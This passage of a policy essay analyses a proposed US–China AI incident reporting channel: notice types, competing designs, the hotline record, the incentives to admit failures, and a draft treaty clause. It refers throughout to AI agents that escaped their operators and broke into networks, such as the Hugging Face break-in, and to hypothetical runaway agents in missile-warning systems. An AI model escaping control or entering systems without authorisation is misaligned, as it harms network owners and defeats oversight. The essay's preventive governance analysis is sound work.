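The evidence for this reading is good but not conclusive. Bessent proposed the channel and has given the most specific account of it, but the two governments' own texts refer only to "incidents", without saying whose. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials had discussed early warnings of "potential threats" before the summit, which could include threats from third parties. Beijing might also use the channel to complain that an American model had broken into a Chinese network.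 Such a complaint would be an observer's notice, but Chinese investigators could send it only after working out where the model came from.

A channel limited to each side's own models would leave a gap. Suppose engineers at a Chinese satellite station find an agent copying files and cannot tell whose it is. China has no incident with its own models to report. The American company running the agent has not noticed that it has escaped, so Washington has nothing to report either. Both governments could follow Bessent's description and still not tell each other about the agent. OpenAI was in the American company's position for a week after the Hugging Face break-in ended.

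"Its models" is also a poor test of responsibility, because the country that developed a model may know nothing about a particular incident. It would be better to ask for notice from any country where a company developed, ran or hosted the agent, since each of those companies may have useful records.

There is still a good case for starting with originator's notices. They produce few false alarms because the sender already knows the cause, and they can alert victims who have noticed nothing, as in the Anthropic break-ins. But at Hugging Face the victim noticed first, so a channel needs both kinds of notice.

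China should be able to send observer's notices quickly. Its cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report the more serious incidents to the authorities within one hour, and most other network operators to report them within four hours. Chinese officials might therefore know that something strange was happening long before an American developer did.

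### Two other designs

In 2024, two years before Bessent's proposal, Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, proposed an AI Incidents Measures Agreement modelled on the 1971 agreement. A close copy would give the two governments a formal commitment and, if it included an equivalent of Article 3, a duty to report unexplained activity. Like the original, it would also leave terms undefined and impose no duty to reply.

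In 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, developed a lighter design. Its channel would be voluntary and civilian-run, with three tiers, and a government could report an incident without attributing it to anyone, just as the word "unidentified" in Article 3 lets a state report an object without saying whose it is. The tiers would let staff practise on small matters and send minor messages with less urgency than a warning about nuclear forces.

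The main difference between the two designs is whether a government has promised to send anything. A binding duty did not produce a notice in November 1979, so legal force alone is not enough. Voluntary arrangements also have a weak record, judging by Russia's complaints about unanswered requests through the UN directory. But a required message reveals less about the sender's fears than a voluntary one, which makes the recipient wonder why the sender chose to write. The duty also gives the official who drafts the message an excuse for an awkward admission.

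A narrow duty within a mostly voluntary channel would keep that advantage where it matters most. For everything else, the institute's design seems the more realistic starting point, because two governments that distrust each other can try it without first agreeing on definitions.

### What officials and experts in the two countries want

Chinese statements about the dialogue have been warm and general. A government spokesperson said in late September that China was willing to keep up exchanges through it, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). At the New York event where Bessent spoke, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, argued that cooperation might not resolve every challenge but that "none can be resolved without it". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated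 Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms looked like an effort to make stability more durable. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

None of these statements commits China to report a failure or answer a question. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), in September the Chinese foreign ministry also dismissed calls to slow development of the most advanced models, arguing that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance of AI.

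The American government is just as wary of restraint. Trump told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" but did not want regulation to put the United States behind China. In the interview after Shenzhen, Bessent said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. An official who thinks this way may not believe a Chinese notice that a model has escaped by accident.

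Outside government, American experts have mostly asked for modest steps. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could get in the way. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The US–Russian experience supports their argument, since the 2013 cyber link went unused until the 2016 dispute, when it carried accusations.

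The dispute over chips, which Bessent kept out of the proposal, could still affect what China is willing to report. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) notes that the two presidents left it unresolved. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. If a Chinese company's agent escaped from one of those data centres, an honest notice would have to include where it had been running, and might give Washington evidence that the company had broken American rules. The US could remove this reason for silence by promising not to use notices to enforce export controls, but American officials would find it hard to make that promise, because a company could then report an incident to protect itself from enforcement.

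### The record of US–China hotlines

China's past use of hotlines is better evidence of whether it would use the new channel than its statements are. The United States and China opened a telephone link between their presidents in 1998. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. President Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not speak to him until 14 May.

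The United States said its planners had used outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav military agency. China did not accept this explanation. The case is the closest parallel to Washington notifying Beijing that a runaway AI agent has broken into a Chinese ministry. The sender has a technical and slightly absurd explanation, the recipient finds a deliberate act more believable, and a working telephone line does not make the explanation more convincing.

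On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on the island, where China held them for 11 days. American diplomats' first calls to the Chinese foreign ministry and military went unanswered for hours.

The two defence ministries added their own telephone link in 2008, but its use also depended on political relations. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between senior commanders and two other series of military meetings. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The same day, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and China declined. Regular contacts between senior officers resumed only after Biden and Xi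 met that November.

American officials often conclude that China will not answer in a crisis. These cases support that conclusion and suggest some reasons for it. Chinese officials may have to wait for the leadership to settle on a position before they can speak. Silence can also be a protest, as it clearly was in 2022. Chinese analysts have long argued that safety mechanisms encourage American ships and aircraft to operate closer to China. Beijing might similarly see an AI channel as a licence for American companies to run risky tests and apologise afterwards.

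A telephone call fails if nobody with authority picks up, but a written notice still arrives, and a technician can start searching logs before any leader has decided what to say. Staffing the channel with civilians would give it only limited protection from political protest. In August 2022 China also suspended climate talks and cooperation against illegal drugs, neither of which involved the armed forces.

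China sometimes sends notices. In 2009 China and Russia agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, and in September 2024 China gave the United States advance notice of an intercontinental missile test into the Pacific. A planned test is the easiest event to report because there is no failure to admit, so these cases show only that China is willing to give the simplest kind of notice about its own activity.

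### What a notice gives away

A state that asks another government about an intruder may alert that government that its own operation has been discovered. This is the most serious objection to observer's notices, and in ordinary spying cases it will often be reason enough not to send one.

The reason for keeping a detection secret is weaker in two situations. One is an accident, because a company that has lost control of an agent doesn't want to help it hide. The other is after the defenders have shut the intruder out, because whoever was running it probably knows by then that it was found. The danger of misreading may last much longer, for example if investigators have removed an agent from a warning network but still don't know why it was there. Defenders will therefore find it easier to send a query just after they have expelled an intruder than while they are watching it. If a channel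 required notice at the moment of detection, they would have to send it when secrecy matters most to them.

### Admitting a failure

An originator's notice has a different drawback. Let *a* be the harm that a government expects from admitting an incident, *s* the harm if the other side discovers the incident after the government has kept quiet, and *d* the chance of that discovery. Silence then costs *ds* on average, so admitting the incident is the better choice when

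*d* > *a* / *s*.

When being found out would be five times as damaging as an admission, the government should report if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20%. The formula leaves out the value of preventing a misunderstanding, which is a further reason to report.

Secrets about private companies' agents are harder to keep than secrets about a military computer, because outside researchers and employees can reveal them and the new reporting laws can require disclosure. Governments may well think the chance of discovery is lower, though, since some victims in 2026 noticed nothing. An agreement can also make admissions less risky, for example with a rule that giving notice does not mean accepting legal responsibility.

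Delay makes being found out more harmful. Even Australia, an ally, complained about OpenAI's late notice, and a rival government would have more reason to think the sender had used the delay to prepare a story.

### Cover stories and probes

A government caught running a deliberate operation could blame a runaway AI agent. The incidents of 2026 make this excuse more believable than it would have been a year earlier.

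How much a notice should reassure its recipient depends on when it arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a certain kind of intrusion are deliberate state operations and 70% are accidents, and that a government responsible for an accident sends an honest notice 60% of the time. If the victim has already found the intrusion, a guilty government has little to lose and might send a false notice half the time. The chance that an intrusion was deliberate, given a notice, is then

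(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 26%,

which is barely below the original 30%. Before the victim has noticed anything, a guilty government would almost never draw attention to its own spies. If it sent a false notice only 1% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.7%.

An early notice is therefore far more convincing than a late one, even if the wording is identical, so an honest government has a strong reason to send one before it finishes investigating.

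If the sender's logs match the victim's, the victim learns that the sender has found the right intrusion, but not that the sender is innocent, because a guilty government would have the same logs. The agent's original instructions would be more useful, as would records from a cloud company in a third country. A government could forge the instructions, but it would have to make them consistent with thousands of steps that the victim had already recorded.

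The opposite trick is to send a false query to find out how well the other side can trace agents. A recipient can limit what it reveals by answering only whether it found a match. If the stolen keys described in a query never existed, a search will find nothing, and the sender will learn little beyond how long the search took. A government that keeps sending false queries will also lose credibility, since the recipient can count how many of its queries have matched anything.

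### When the act may be hostile

Hostile acts are hard to keep out of an incident channel because the observer often cannot tell whether an act is hostile. An accidental break-in and a spying campaign can look alike from inside the victim's network. Excluding hostile acts still seems natural, since a government that believes it is under attack will want to send a warning or respond, and a form designed for accidents would be the wrong place to do either.

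The rule therefore has to depend on what the observer knows when it sends the query. If investigators do not know who is responsible or why, they can use the channel. If they later find evidence of an attack, the government can raise the matter elsewhere, and the earlier query should not count as conceding that the event was an accident.

A recipient that is running the operation can lie, stay silent or decline to help. Declining is the least harmful, because it keeps the recipient's honest denials on other occasions credible. But if the recipient declined only when it was guilty, declining would amount to a confession. It would also have to decline in some innocent cases, for instance when a search would expose a secret system. Intelligence agencies already refuse to confirm or deny many things for this reason.

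No government will report its own secret operations, so investigators can never conclude from silence whether an intrusion was an accident. But the channel can separate some of the accidents from the rest, which leaves investigators with fewer cases to worry about.

### An illustrative clause

The following draft applies the idea of Article 3 to AI. It is only an illustration, and neither government has proposed it.

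> 1. Each Party shall notify the other if it detects activity that appears to come from an AI system in networks or sensors that serve its missile warning or nuclear command, cannot establish the origin or purpose of the activity within six hours, and believes its own commanders could mistake it for preparation for an attack. It shall give notice at once if it changes the readiness of its forces because of the activity.
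>
> 2. Each Party shall notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system developed, operated or hosted in its territory has, without its authorisation, entered or disrupted the other Party's government networks or essential services.
>
> 3. Either Party may use the same form to ask about any other unexplained activity.
>
> 4. The receiving Party shall acknowledge a notice within two hours. Within 24 hours it shall state which records it has searched, or that it cannot assist.
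>
> 5. A notice need not identify the affected system or the method of detection. It is neither an accusation nor an admission of responsibility, and it does not limit any other response.
>
> 6. The Parties shall exchange test messages every month.

Paragraph 1 covers notice by the state that observes the activity, which Bessent's description leaves out. Notice depends on whether that state's own commanders might misread the activity, which its government can judge much better than how its rival would react. The six-hour delay gives network defenders time to rule out a faulty script or their own security testers as the cause. If the government changes the readiness of its forces, the delay no longer applies, because the rival may see the change and need an explanation for it.

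Paragraph 2 is broader because the sender already knows what happened, so a flood of false alarms is unlikely. Paragraph 3 keeps the threshold low for quiet questions, which also hides the importance of the affected system. If every message concerned missile warning, the recipient could infer from receiving one that the affected system was part of the warning network. If only one message in 20 did, the recipient could infer much less. A notice about a change in readiness would still stand out.

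| Objection | What the clause offers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A notice reveals what the sender can detect | The sender can withhold the system and the method, and has six hours in which to shut the intruder out | The intruder may still learn that someone has noticed |
| It admits a failure | A notice is not an admission of responsibility | Political embarrassment |
| It may be a cover story | The 24-hour limit favours early notices, and the victim keeps every other response | A guilty government can still write first |
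| It may be a probe | The recipient can say that it is unable to assist | The speed of the answer reveals something |
| Nobody answers | The message is in writing, and a missed monthly test exposes a dead line early | Either side can stop replying as a protest |
| The act may be hostile | The sender does not have to know the culprit or the motive | The culprit may lie |

The clause addresses objections that come from uncertainty better than those that come from politics. It could not, for example, have made Jiang take Clinton's call in 1999. The monthly tests would at least show within weeks that a government had stopped answering, so its rival would not first discover this during an emergency.

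The two governments could adopt most of the draft, paragraphs 3 to 6, without a treaty, as working rules for the channel they have already agreed to set up. The duties in paragraphs 1 and 2 would be harder to negotiate, especially the first, because each side would have to admit that an AI agent might get into its most sensitive networks.

None of the publicly known incidents of 2026 would have come under paragraph 1, since none involved missile warning or nuclear command. Several would have come under paragraph 2 if the victims had been Chinese government bodies, but only once the American government had learned of the incidents. A company that discovers a break-in has no general duty to tell the American government within a day. A government can promise a rival prompt notice only if it requires its own companies to report promptly.
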